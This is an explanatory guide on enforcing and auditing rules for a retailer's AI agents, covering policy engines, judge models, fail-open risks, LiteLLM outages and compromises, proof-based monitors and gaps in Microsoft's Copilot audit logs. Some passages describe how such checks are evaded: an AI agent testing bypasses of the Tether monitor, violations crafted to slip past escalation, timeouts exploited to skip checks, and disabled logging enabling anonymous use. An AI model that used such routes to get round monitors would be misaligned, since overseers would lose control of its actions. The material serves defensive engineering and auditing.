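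The retailer can therefore save more time by preventing pointless attempts than by buying a faster engine. If the returns chatbot's instructions mention the €200 limit, the chatbot can ask for approval before it requests a larger refund. The engine still enforces the limit if the chatbot ignores the instruction.

Monitoring at the operating system level can be considerably slower. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that traces how each of an agent's commands affects files and the network. The standard tracing tool slowed the experiments, and the paper suggests a faster replacement.

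### A delay budget for a 30-step task

Classifiers and judge models take much longer than a policy engine. A classifier runs a neural network over the text. A judge model must also process the rule and the conversation, then generate its verdict one token at a time. The delay depends on the hardware, the length of the conversation and how many other requests are waiting, so the retailer should measure it on its own traffic at the busiest time of day. The figures in this budget are illustrative.

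| Check | Delay when it runs | Share of tool calls | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | 1 ms | 100% | 1 ms |
| Classifier | 60 ms | 100% | 60 ms |
| Judge model | 800 ms | 5% | 40 ms |
| Total | | | 101 ms |

An agent that makes 30 tool calls in sequence would wait about 3 seconds in total, or almost 26 seconds if the judge checked every call. That longer delay would be acceptable for the retailer's overnight batch jobs but not for a customer on the telephone.

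The 101 ms figure is an average. About 95% of calls take 61 ms, and the 5% that need a judge take 861 ms. If the calls that need a judge are spread at random, about 21% of 30-call tasks never need one and are delayed by 1.8 seconds in total. About 6% need a judge at least four times and are delayed by 5 seconds or more.

Long tasks are also more likely to include an unusually slow check. A check's 99th-percentile delay is the time within which 99% of calls finish. If *q* is the share of calls that take longer than some limit, the chance that at least one of *n* calls does so is:

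1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a task makes 30 calls, the chance that at least one is slower than the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 26%. So a delay that affects one call in a hundred affects about one task in four. This calculation is exact only if the calls are independent. In practice, slow calls tend to cluster when a server is overloaded, so fewer tasks would be affected, but each of those would have several slow calls.

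### Ways to reduce the delay

**Parallel checks.** Running the classifier and the judge model at the same time only cuts the wait for a call that needs both from 861 ms to 801 ms. The retailer would also have to pay for a judge on every call, because it couldn't wait for the classifier's result to decide which calls need one. Overlapping a check with the model's own work saves more time. If the model takes two seconds to write an answer, a classifier can check the customer's message in that time, and the harness can discard the answer if the message fails. This wastes some model time on rejected messages. The retailer shouldn't overlap a check with an action it can't undo, such as a refund.

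The company can cache verdicts and reuse them when the same request comes again. Caching suits slow checks on text that rarely changes, such as a tool description or a standard answer about opening hours. It is pointless for the policy engine, which takes 1 ms, and it can be dangerous. If the engine reused its decision to allow a €200 refund, an identical second request would pass without checking the order's earlier refunds. Each cached verdict must apply only to the same rule version and to exactly the material the judge read.

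Stale data can also block legitimate work. For about three hours on 23 February 2026, users of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to models from many suppliers, could not use a new Anthropic model even though their rules allowed every Anthropic model. According to LiteLLM's incident report, the gateway had loaded the new model's details but was still checking requests against an old list of Anthropic's models.

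**Sampling and escalation** both send only some requests to the judge. Sampling picks them at random, while escalation picks those that a faster check flags as doubtful. Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's 1,000,000 daily requests break a rule, and the judge catches 90% of the violations it checks. Suppose also that the 5% of requests a classifier rates most doubtful include 70% of the violations.

| Requests the judge reads | Judge calls a day | Average delay | Violations stopped |
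|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 801 ms | 900 |
| The most doubtful 5% | 50,000 | 101 ms | 630 |
| A random 5% | 50,000 | 41 ms | 45 |

Random sampling stops few violations, but it is a good way to discover that a deployment has a fault. If a chatbot broke a rule 100 times a day, a 5% sample of its answers would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one violation. The judge could read the sample afterwards without delaying any answers.

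Escalation stops far more violations, but it misses the 30% that the classifier labels as ordinary, and an attacker can design violations to fall in that group. For high-risk tools, the retailer should send every call to the judge, whatever the classifier's score.

A gateway can collect a streamed answer in blocks and release each block after checking it. Suppose a model writes 25 words a second and the answer is 300 words long. If the gateway must check the whole answer at once, the customer waits 12 seconds before seeing anything. With 50-word blocks, the first text appears after about 2 seconds, and with 10-word blocks, after about 0.4 seconds. But 10-word blocks require 30 checks instead of six, and each early check has less context.

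The gateway should check each new block together with the earlier ones, since a sentence may span two blocks. A short claim such as "Yes, I'm Jane" would probably fall within one block, so the check could stop it. But a chatbot that implies over several paragraphs that it once worked in a lamp shop might not clearly break the rule until the customer has read most of the answer.

### Failing open and failing closed

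If a check is unavailable, the enforcement point can let the request through unchecked (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). The better choice depends on the kind of rule and whether someone can correct the result afterwards.

| Kind of rule | Example | When the check is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | A refund to a card other than the original | Refuse, and let staff handle urgent cases |
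| Limit | No more than €200 per order without approval | Refuse, because an old total may be too low |
| Forbidden content | A chatbot claiming to be human | Send customers a fixed reply and offer a person; let low-risk internal text through and check it later |
| Required addition | The AI notice | Show the notice built into the chat window; hold the answer if the notice can't appear |
| Required record | An entry in the decision log | Save it locally and send it later; refuse payments if that fails too |

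Khan argues for failing closed on irreversible actions, because failing open turns an outage into a bypass. Khan tested this by running tools with SoundGate switched off, and then by killing SoundGate in the middle of a session. The tools did not act in either case. After a restart, SoundGate released new actions but still blocked a repeat of one it had released before the crash, because it saves each release to disk before it answers. If it finds damage in the middle of that record, it does not start, since it might otherwise allow a second payment.

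An approval can also stall because the approver is away, which can cause a longer delay than any of the automatic checks. Khan's remedy is a timer that rejects the action after a deadline, and a later approval doesn't release it. For a €300 refund, a one-day deadline would be better than leaving the customer to wait indefinitely.

A gateway that carries the traffic and holds the suppliers' keys can't fail open. A deployment can keep working during an outage only if it has a spare key and a second route to the supplier. Both would also work when the gateway is running, so a developer could use them to avoid the checks. The retailer should restrict such a route to a few deployments, keep it switched off until it is needed, and have someone outside the development team approve its use.

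Failing open can let many requests through unchecked even when nothing has broken down. Suppose a check has one second to reply, as in Copilot Studio's hook for outside checkers, and 1% of its replies take longer. If the retailer sent all its traffic through this check and let requests proceed when the reply was late, 10,000 requests a day would go unchecked. An attacker could raise that share by sending very long messages that slow the check down. When the company measures how many violations a check stops, it should count every timeout that lets a request through as a miss, as Sistla and colleagues did in their evaluation.

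### What 99.9% availability means

A gateway with 99.9% availability is down for about 43 minutes every 30 days. If all of the retailer's traffic depended on it and arrived evenly, the outage would affect about 30,000 of the month's 30 million requests. For the 26 deployments that do use the gateways, the number is about 28,000. An outage on the busiest shopping day would affect many more.

Suppose again that 0.1% of requests break a rule. If the gateway fails open, about 30 violations go unchecked, and a working check with a 90% detection rate would have stopped 27 of them. If it fails closed, the company refuses 29,970 legitimate requests to stop those 30. Failing closed isn't worth it to prevent rude language in internal summaries, but it may be for a tool that can export the customer database, where a single violation could do more harm than the loss of a morning's work.

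Availability falls when a request needs several services. If the gateway, the policy engine, the classifier and the payment records each have 99.9% availability and fail independently, all four are working 99.6% of the time, which means almost three hours of outage in 30 days.

Adding a second copy of a service reduces downtime. If the two copies fail independently and either can do the job, both are down at the same time for less than three seconds in 30 days. But copies that run the same software and depend on the same database often fail together, which makes the three-second estimate far too low.

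### How LiteLLM gateways failed in 2026

One business that used LiteLLM lost a whole group of gateway servers this way between 7 and 9 September 2026. LiteLLM's report describes two waves of crashes in which servers ran out of memory. Thousands of requests failed, and callers gave up waiting on tens of thousands more.

The fault occurred only when the customer's model supplier kept returning errors, which made the gateway keep retrying, while a shared data store was also unreachable. The gateway's record of its failed attempts then roughly doubled in size with each retry, and one process grew to 61 gigabytes. The cause was a one-line change from August, meant to hide passwords in those records. LiteLLM's developers had merged a fix on 3 September, but two days later they released the stable version without it.

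Running a mixture of versions might have prevented this outage, because earlier stable versions did not have the fault that caused it. If the customer had upgraded half of its servers and waited a week before upgrading the rest, the older half could have kept working. Adding more servers would not have helped, because every copy had the same fault.

In April, brief database problems caused full gateway outages for several LiteLLM customers. The gateway froze while trying to reconnect, typically for 30 to 120 seconds, and could not answer Kubernetes's routine check that it was still running, so Kubernetes killed and restarted it. The reconnection code was meant to keep the gateway running through such problems, so a company should test it by deliberately disconnecting the database.

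A gateway can also raise costs while every request succeeds. From 4 to 10 July, two LiteLLM versions moved part of the prompt when they passed requests from Claude Code to Amazon Bedrock. This stopped Bedrock from reusing much of the text it had already processed. Customers who reported the problem were spending two to three times as much a day for the same use. An availability monitor would have missed this, so the retailer should also set alerts on its spending.

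### The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026

LiteLLM gives applications a single interface for calling models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and dozens of other suppliers. It routes each call, spreads the load and keeps logs. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, developers and automated systems download it 3.4 million times a day.

On 24 March, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM containing code for stealing credentials on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the code collected sensitive files and sent them to an outside server. According to the project's own account, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the first malicious version appeared at 10:39 UTC, and the two were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI and the LiteLLM team had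 deleted both by 16:00.

Trend Micro says the quarantine came about three hours after publication, so a company checking whether it installed one of these versions should search its records up to the deletion at 16:00. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads. This isn't a count of victims, because one company's automated systems may download the same package many times a day.

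The quick discovery was partly luck. The malicious code had a bug that overloaded computers, and a researcher whose machine it disrupted raised the alarm. Trend Micro thinks that without the bug, the code could have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

Dholakia and Jaff trace the incident to a compromised security scanner in LiteLLM's release process. The scanner ran in an environment that also contained the credentials for publishing new versions. The project replaced its credentials and paused releases, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean new version on 30 March. For the six days until then, users who needed an unrelated fix had no new version to install.

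### Why a gateway's keys attract attackers

Researchers at the software security company Sonatype explain in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* why a program that connects applications to several AI suppliers appeals to attackers. The program often has access to the keys for all the suppliers, so an attacker can steal the keys without breaking into any supplier.

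Keeping the payment password behind the gateway prevents an agent from calling the payment system directly, but it also gives the password to anyone who controls the gateway. An attacker with that control could also read the retailer's AI traffic, approve forbidden actions and write false entries in the decision log.

The retailer can limit the damage by giving the gateway short-lived keys that cover only the necessary operations and have a spending cap. If the payment system also enforces the €200 limit and the original-card rule, an attacker with the gateway's password could still issue many unwanted refunds, but the money would go to the customers who had paid.

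Logs need the same care. Six days before the compromise, LiteLLM reported that log entries from some custom safety checks could contain users' access keys in plain text. Anyone allowed to read those logs could have copied the keys.

The project improved its release process after March, but attackers compromised it again on 21 October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that LiteLLM had accidentally published a file containing an internal key in May, and removed the file but never cancelled the key. This time the malicious version was on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of its release, someone was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach.

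LiteLLM's own release process built and signed the October version, so checking the signature would not have revealed the compromise. Waiting a few days before installing new versions would have avoided both compromises. After March, LiteLLM announced plans for a similar waiting period for the outside software it uses.

### One shared gateway or many separate ones

If each deployment has its own gateway, no single gateway holds every key, but someone has to configure and update them all. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of roughly 3,000 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication.

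That rate probably doesn't apply to gateways inside a well-run company, since a gateway open to the whole internet is more likely to have a careless owner, but it is still useful for a rough comparison. Suppose each of the retailer's 26 connected deployments had its own gateway, each with a 10% chance of a serious configuration mistake.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one bad gateway | Deployments exposed, on average | Deployments one bad gateway exposes |
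|---|---|---|---|
| 26 gateways, 10% chance each | 94% | 2.6 | 1 |
| One gateway, 10% chance | 10% | 2.6 | 26 |
| One gateway, 2% chance | 2% | 0.5 | 26 |

If each gateway is equally likely to have a mistake, a shared gateway and separate gateways expose the same number of deployments on average. Sharing a gateway lowers the average only if the central team makes fewer mistakes than the separate teams would. This seems likely if the company has a few security specialists and dozens of developers with other work to do. Even then, the worst case is much worse with a shared gateway, because one mistake exposes every deployment.

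Separate gateways also protect a company much less against a compromised supplier than against its own mistakes. If all 26 run LiteLLM and update automatically, they would all install the same malicious release. Teams that are slow to update might avoid it, but they would also be slow to install security fixes.

Those fixes are becoming more urgent. LiteLLM (2026) explained in October that attackers with AI agents can use a public fix to work out the flaw immediately, before users have upgraded. The project now plans to release fixes for the most severe flaws early through a private channel. A company that normally waits a few days before updating therefore needs an exception for severe flaws, and someone who can decide the same day whether to apply it. This is realistic for a central team with two gateways, but much less so for 26 teams.

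The best compromise for the retailer is a small number of gateways. One can handle model traffic and another the tools, with different credentials, so that an attacker who steals the model suppliers' keys doesn't also get the payment password. Both gateways can apply the same central rules. Each should run on at least two servers, and the team should upgrade one server first and watch it for a few days.

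## Verifying that the rules are enforced

If an auditor asks the retailer to show that no AI system refunds more than €200 on an order without approval, a rule file, a diagram of the gateway and a log with thousands of refusals are not enough. All of these could be genuine while some customers still get €600 refunded without approval. To rule that out, the retailer has to answer four separate questions.

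| Question | How the refund rule could fail | Main way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule match what its authors meant? | It limits each refund instead of each order | Tests and automated analysis of the rule |
| Does the engine apply the rule correctly? | It works from an out-of-date refund total | Proofs, random tests, and checks on the facts it receives |
| Did every action receive a decision? | A batch job calls the payment system directly | Comparison of the decision log with an independent record |
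| Did the required result reach the user or the outside world? | The gateway refuses a refund, but a retry pays it anyway | Probes, which are test requests with a known correct outcome |

Evidence that answers one question about enforcement often doesn't help answer another. For example, a proof that the engine applies a limit correctly doesn't show whether a batch job that never contacts the engine stays within that limit.

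### Tests and analysis of the rule

A unit test gives the engine a description of a request and checks whether the engine's decision matches the expected one. The retailer can run thousands of these tests after every edit, but each covers only one request, and people tend to write tests for mistakes they have already thought of.

The company can check its tests by damaging the rule on purpose. Someone deletes the original-card condition, or changes "at most €200" to "less than €200", and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, none of them checks that part of the rule. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) made 67 such changes in their work on *Agenra*, a policy language for agents. After each change, they searched for a run that broke the intended rules and for a run that did useful work. Seven of the damaged policies failed to load. Another 29 allowed something forbidden, blocked useful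 work, or both. The remaining 31 changed neither result. Some of those may be harmless, but a person would have to read them to find out.

Automated analysis covers every possible request. Cedar's analyser, which compares two sets of rules, can also check a general property, such as that the rules never allow an unapproved refund above €200. Someone writes a short reference policy that allows everything except those refunds, and the analyser looks for any request that the real rules allow but the reference denies. A finance manager can read the reference even if the real rules run to several pages. But if the reference limits each refund and the manager meant to limit the total refunded per order, the rules can pass the check and still be wrong.

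### Edits that break legitimate work

Loosening a rule can stop an agent from doing its job. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent has two permissions, the first to delete file B once and the second to delete file A once. The engine counts each deletion against the first permission that covers it, so the agent can delete A and then B. If the first permission is widened to cover either file, deleting A uses it up. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can delete A again but can't delete B.

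Agenra checks an edit by comparing what remains of each permission under the old and new rules. If the new rules allow every step the old rules allow, and this stays true after each step, then every old workflow still works, however long it is. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies the comparison. On 51 edits, the method approved all 21 that preserved existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. Checking took about a tenth of a second. The researchers wrote the 51 edits themselves, so these results don't predict how often a company's real edits would pass. The method can also fail to approve a harmless edit.

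Approval also doesn't guarantee that an edit is safe. In another test, doubling an agent's email limit kept every old workflow working but allowed a second email that the original task prohibited.

Shivakumar and colleagues also tried Agenra on a real change to the open-source app builder Dyad, which raised its free-message allowance from five to ten. Agenra approved the change. When they ran Dyad's own code, they found that it differed from their model in two ways. Dyad gives back the allowance when a message fails, and it resets the allowance over time. The proof therefore covers only successful messages within one period. Anyone who relies on a proof about a model of a system needs to compare the model with the system itself.

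### VeriGuard: proving that code meets its constraints

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, go from a written security request to proved code in four steps:

1. A language model writes a policy function in Python, together with constraints, which are conditions that must hold before and after the function runs.
2. The system lists ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading.
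3. A model writes unit tests, and the system revises the code until it passes or reaches a maximum number of attempts.
4. A program verifier tries to prove that the function meets the constraints for every permitted input. If it fails, the system uses the error to revise the code or the constraints.

For the refund rule, one constraint could be that the function returns "allow" only if the order's total is at most €200 or a staff member has approved the refund. A proof that the code meets this constraint would cover every possible amount. But a language model writes the constraint, and if it wrote €2,000 by mistake, code with a €2,000 limit would pass. Miculicich and colleagues accept that a user has to check the constraints by hand.

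VeriGuard also uses a model at runtime to read the agent's data and fill in the function's inputs. The proof does not check those inputs. On a benchmark of web tasks with rules about what each user may do, VeriGuard decided between 95.1% and 97.2% of cases correctly, depending on the model. The errors could come from the constraints or from the inputs the model extracted. VeriGuard made no errors on a benchmark of access to hospital data.

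The attack tests give little evidence about the value of the proof. No attack succeeded against VeriGuard in its best configuration, but none succeeded against an ordinary judge model either. VeriGuard's advantage was that agents finished more of their tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, they finished 63.3%, compared with 40.2% under the judge model. When the team added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before the proof step was added. Proofs are more useful for unusual inputs that a benchmark doesn't contain.

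### Tether: proving properties of a whole policy

Tether, a monitor by Sistla and colleagues, runs each of an agent's commands in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests. It records the command's calls to the operating system, translates them into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks those against the policy. If the policy allows the actions, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise, it discards them.

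In Tether, files carry labels such as "public" or "secret", and data keeps its label when it is copied. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and uploads the file again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, even though the two commands are identical.

The team proved seven properties of a 24-rule policy, including that secret data never leaves the local network, whatever sequence of permitted actions the agent takes. A language model wrote the proofs. This is much less risky than having a model write VeriGuard's constraints, because Lean rejects faulty proofs but no automatic check catches a constraint that misstates the user's wishes. People can therefore leave the proofs to a model as long as they read the properties themselves.

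The proofs apply only to the translated actions, so they would hold even if Tether's translation were wrong. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating chains of file operations with known results, carrying them out in randomly chosen ways, and comparing the decisions. They also had an AI agent try to get around the monitor. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed gaps the proofs didn't cover, including hard links (second names for the same file).

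On two benchmarks of coding tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. The scope excludes background programs, databases and attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as malicious code in a file the agent may edit. By the Tether team's count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require something that can interpret content. The team refined the policy using runs from these benchmarks, so the results probably overstate how well it works.

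| System | What it proves | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGuard | The policy code meets its written constraints | The constraints match the request; a model extracts the right facts |
| Agenra | An edit preserves old workflows; the core of the engine counts limits and checks the origin of arguments as defined | The code that passes calls to the engine; the labels on data; tools that do only what they declare |
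| Tether | A policy has certain properties for any sequence of actions | The tracing and translation of commands; the initial labels on files |

None of these systems can enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. In Agenra's main example, an agent is allowed to send Alice a cleaned version of a private report. The original policy checked that the text was public but not that it came from the cleaning tool, so the engine applied the policy as written and allowed unrelated public text. The researchers added a rule that the text must come from the cleaning tool, but an attacker's text could still pass if the agent ran it through the tool first. Preventing that required another rule.

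The program that a company runs may also differ from the version that someone proved correct. Sistla and colleagues note that Cedar's developers address this with differential testing, in which they run the fast production engine and a formal specification in Lean on the same inputs and compare the results. The retailer could do something similar without writing any proofs. Before upgrading an engine, it can replay a week of logged requests through the old and new versions and investigate every decision that differs. It should also compare the refund totals in a sample of log entries with the payment records, since both versions would make the same mistake if they received the same wrong total.

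### Comparing the decision log with an independent record

The retailer can compare its payment records with its decision log to find refunds that received no decision. To make the comparison reliable, the gateway can attach a unique number to each decision, and the payment system can store that number with the refund. A daily job then matches the two sets of records.

| Decision log | Payment records | Likely explanation |
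|---|---|---|
| Allow | The same order, amount and card | Normal operation |
| Allow | A different amount or card | Something changed the request after the check |
| Allow | No refund | The payment failed or is still waiting |
| Deny | A refund with the same decision number | The denial did not hold |
| No entry | A refund | A bypass, a lost log entry or a refund by staff |

Without a shared number, the job has to match refunds by order, amount and time, which is unreliable when a customer receives two equal refunds. Staff refunds need their own label, or they will hide real bypasses among hundreds of legitimate exceptions.

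Some actions, such as an assistant reading and summarising a document, leave no second record comparable to a payment ledger. The company can create one by performing a known list of actions and looking for each in the log, much as the guardscope researchers did with their 15 fixed actions. This method revealed two failures at Microsoft.

### Two gaps in Microsoft's logs

According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit log records Copilot's activity automatically once an organisation turns auditing on. But on 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of a software start-up, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without the log showing that the file had been accessed, as he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. The gap concerned files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document store (Office 365 for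 IT Pros, *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, 2025). It depended on how the user phrased the request, so an employee could have read a confidential document through Copilot and left no usable trace.

Microsoft fixed the problem in August 2025 but told Korman it did not plan to inform customers, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. In August 2024, a speaker at the Black Hat security conference had already pointed out errors in these logs. A company that investigated a leak in the year between could therefore have cleared someone based on an incomplete log.

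The other gap involved changes to the agents themselves. Katie Knowles of the monitoring company Datadog created an agent in Copilot Studio, changed its settings, and waited 24 hours for the log entries that Microsoft's documentation listed. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that four kinds of change left no entry between at least 29 August and 25 September 2025: sharing an agent, publishing it, changing how users sign in, and changing its conversation logging.

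Someone with editing rights could have removed the sign-in requirement, turned off conversation logging and then used the agent anonymously. Neither the changes nor the conversations would have appeared in the logs. Testing whether administrative changes are logged is therefore at least as important as testing whether ordinary requests are.

Microsoft fixed all four by October, and Datadog confirmed it. In November, two of the four were missing again in some tests. By March 2026 they were still unreliable, and Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem. A single successful retest would have given customers false confidence, so the retailer should run an automatic test regularly, perhaps once a week, that changes a setting on a test agent and raises an alert if no entry appears within a day.

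### Governed MCP's withdrawn claim

A claim of complete mediation, meaning that every agent action passes through a check, is only as reliable as the list of paths it is based on. In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) describes a gateway in the core of an experimental operating system, where agents can't alter it. Son claimed in the first version of the paper that all 123 paths from agents to the system passed through a check, but rebuilt the test that lists the paths for the July 2026 revision and got a different result.

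| Kind of path | Number |
|---|---|
| Goes through a check | 43 |
| Needs no check, because it only reads descriptions or reaches no protected resource | 10 |
| Reaches a protected resource without a check | 6 |

Of the 49 paths that need a check, 43 have one, or about 88%. The other six let programs store and retrieve data, fetch content and exchange messages. Son withdrew the claim of 100% coverage and now claims complete mediation only for two groups of paths, the tools and the functions available to sandboxed agents.

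The correction makes the paper more believable and shows what to ask of other vendors. Readers can't check a claim of "100%" without a list of paths, and such a list soon goes out of date as developers add features. Evidence also has to be saved. Some of the first version's headline results had existed only as screen output, so Son repeated the tests and archived the results.

Checking every tool call would still leave errors. In a test of 101 calls, the full gateway blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and 9 of the 64 harmless ones.

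### Probes through the real interface

A probe should take the same route as a real customer. To test the refund limit, a tester opens the public chat window, asks for a €250 refund on a test order, and then checks the payment records, because the chatbot may say it refused a refund that the payment system has already made. To test the AI notice, the tester starts a new session on an ordinary phone and captures the screen.

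Probes that test whether a model discloses it is an AI need a clear standard for passing. Gausen and colleagues sorted answers into explicit disclosure, ambiguity and denial, and counted only explicit disclosure as a pass, so an ambiguous answer such as "I don't really identify as anything" would fail. They also found that results from text don't carry over to speech. GPT-4o disclosed more often by voice than in text, while another company's voice model had mixed results. The retailer's telephone bot therefore needs its own spoken probes.

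Even a long run of successes leaves some uncertainty. If a rule fails at a rate *p* and the probes are independent, the chance that *n* probes all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Probes, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
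| 75 | About 4% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Suppose a rule applies to all 40 of the retailer's deployments, and each passes 75 probes. The 3,000 clean results put an upper bound of 0.1% on the average failure rate across deployments, but the upper bound for any single deployment is still about 4%. If one deployment failed 4% of the time and the other 39 never failed, the average would be 0.1%, and the faulty deployment would have about a 5% chance of passing all 75 probes.

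The average can also mislead because it gives every deployment the same weight. If the faulty deployment handled a fifth of the retailer's requests, the rule would fail in 0.8% of all requests, eight times the bound on the average. Bounding each deployment's failure rate at 0.1% would take 120,000 probes. The retailer would do better to run 3,000 probes on the returns chatbot, which can pay out money, and far fewer on the tool that summarises meetings.

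These bounds apply only to the kinds of situation the probes represent. If the company asks "Are you human?" 75 times in the same words, it learns only about that question in the first message of an English conversation. The probes should vary in wording, language, channel and length of conversation. Repeating a test of an exact rule is nearly useless because the engine will return the same answer each time. Thousands of test messages in the inbox would have missed the Copilot fault that affected only Sent Items and Drafts.

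If the retailer spreads 75 probes over 30 days, it runs two or three a day on each deployment. It would usually notice a complete failure within a day, but a fault that affects one session in ten would take about four days on average to detect.

### Outside audits of AI labels

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, used probes to test how social media platforms label AI content. On 21 September 2026 they made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools, uploaded them to four platforms from new accounts, and checked for automatic labels 24 hours later. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

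| Platform | Uploads labelled, September 2026 | Share labelled in an earlier test by Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 14% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | About a third |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | Not tested |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | About 50% |

The comparison over time is rough because Indicator used content from only three companies' models. The September sample is also small, with at most one image and one video from each tool.

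Few of the failures occurred because a file lacked a machine-readable signal. Before uploading, the researchers confirmed that 15 of the 17 files carried one, such as metadata naming the AI tool. The platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads of those 15 files. For the other 18, the signal was lost or ignored at the next step. An audit that examined only the files as they left the AI tools would have found almost no problems.

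Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts and had experts examine 500 of them. Only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified had a label from the platform, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The experts could not always be sure what was AI-made, so the 33% figure is less certain than the upload results. An unlabelled post does not necessarily break EU law, which lists labelling as one way for large platforms to reduce risks but does not strictly require it.

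The retailer can't rely on the platform to show a label on its lamp video with the invented customer. Most of the original signals disappeared when the platforms processed the files, although the marks that Google's and OpenAI's own tools detect survived. Instagram and YouTube also place some labels in the post's description, one or two taps away. The retailer should put the label in the picture itself, publish the video, and look at it on a phone as a customer would.

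Internal audits of chatbot notices can be much quicker. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that checked its own chatbot against Article 50(1), the EU duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. The company found a feature name that suggested a chatbot, a familiar AI icon, and an opening message warning that AI can make mistakes. Checking and recording the results took about two hours.

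That is reasonable evidence of a sound design, and most companies could afford it. It doesn't show that the message appears in every session, or that the chatbot tells the truth when someone asks. The tests by Diep and by Gausen and colleagues don't show this either, because they measured models under set instructions, so the retailer has to probe its own live chatbots.

### Signed records and hardware attestation

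An auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the decision log. One protection is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Son's gateway builds such a chain in less than a microsecond per entry.

Son acknowledges two limits. The chain starts over whenever the machine restarts, so it can't link the entries from before and after. The system also keeps up to about 30,000 of the newest entries in memory until it saves them, and a crash could destroy any that are unsaved. The retailer's gateways handle 940,000 requests a day, which would fill that space in about 46 minutes. Saving every entry immediately would add about a millisecond per request, which Son considered too slow. The retailer should accept that delay for refunds, since a classifier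 already takes far longer.

A digital signature on each entry also shows which key signed it. A useful record contains the deployment, the request, the facts the engine used, the rule version, the decision and a running number, so that a gap reveals a deleted entry. An attacker who controls the gateway may be able to sign false entries, or drop the newest ones and reuse their numbers. If the gateway sends the latest hash to a separate system every minute, the attacker could rewrite only the last minute of entries without detection.

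Hardware attestation addresses a different doubt, which is whether the gateway is running the software that the company approved:

1. As the machine starts, a security chip records a hash of each program that it loads.
2. The auditor's software sends the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
3. The chip signs the number and the hashes with a key that never leaves it.
4. The auditor's software compares the hashes with those of the approved release.

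If the measurement includes the rule files, it also identifies the rule version. This could be especially useful for software bought from a vendor, since the retailer can't inspect the vendor's machines.

Attestation can show which code the machine loaded, but not whether the code or the rule was right. If the retailer had approved LiteLLM's malicious October release, attestation would have confirmed that the gateway was running the approved software. Attestation also can't show that all calls go through the gateway, because an agent that calls the payment system directly never touches the attested machine.

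### Evidence an auditor should request

| Request | What the auditor should look for |
|---|---|
| The source of each rule, its agreed interpretation and its tests | Expected outcomes from someone who knows the rule's purpose; tests that fail when someone damages the rule |
| The assumptions behind any proof or vendor guarantee | A separate test of each assumption, especially of facts that a model extracts |
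| A dated list of deployments and of the routes from each to its tools | How the company compiled the list, and which routes it knows to be unchecked |
| The decision log and an independent record for the same period | Actions without a decision; denials that did not hold |
| Results of regular log tests | Known actions, including changes to settings, that left no entry |
| Probe results for each deployment | The wording, language, channel and date of each probe; every failure, and what the company did about it |
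| Signed records or attestation, where they exist | The rule version in force, gaps in the numbering, and who controls the keys |
| A list of outages and exceptions | Periods when a check failed open, and exceptions past their end date |

The auditor should choose the cases, because a company that picks its own examples will tend to pick ones that work. For the refund rule, the auditor draws 300 refunds made by AI systems at random from the payment records, traces each to its entry in the decision log, and checks the amount, the card and any approval against the system that supplied each. If all 300 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such refunds lack a valid decision.
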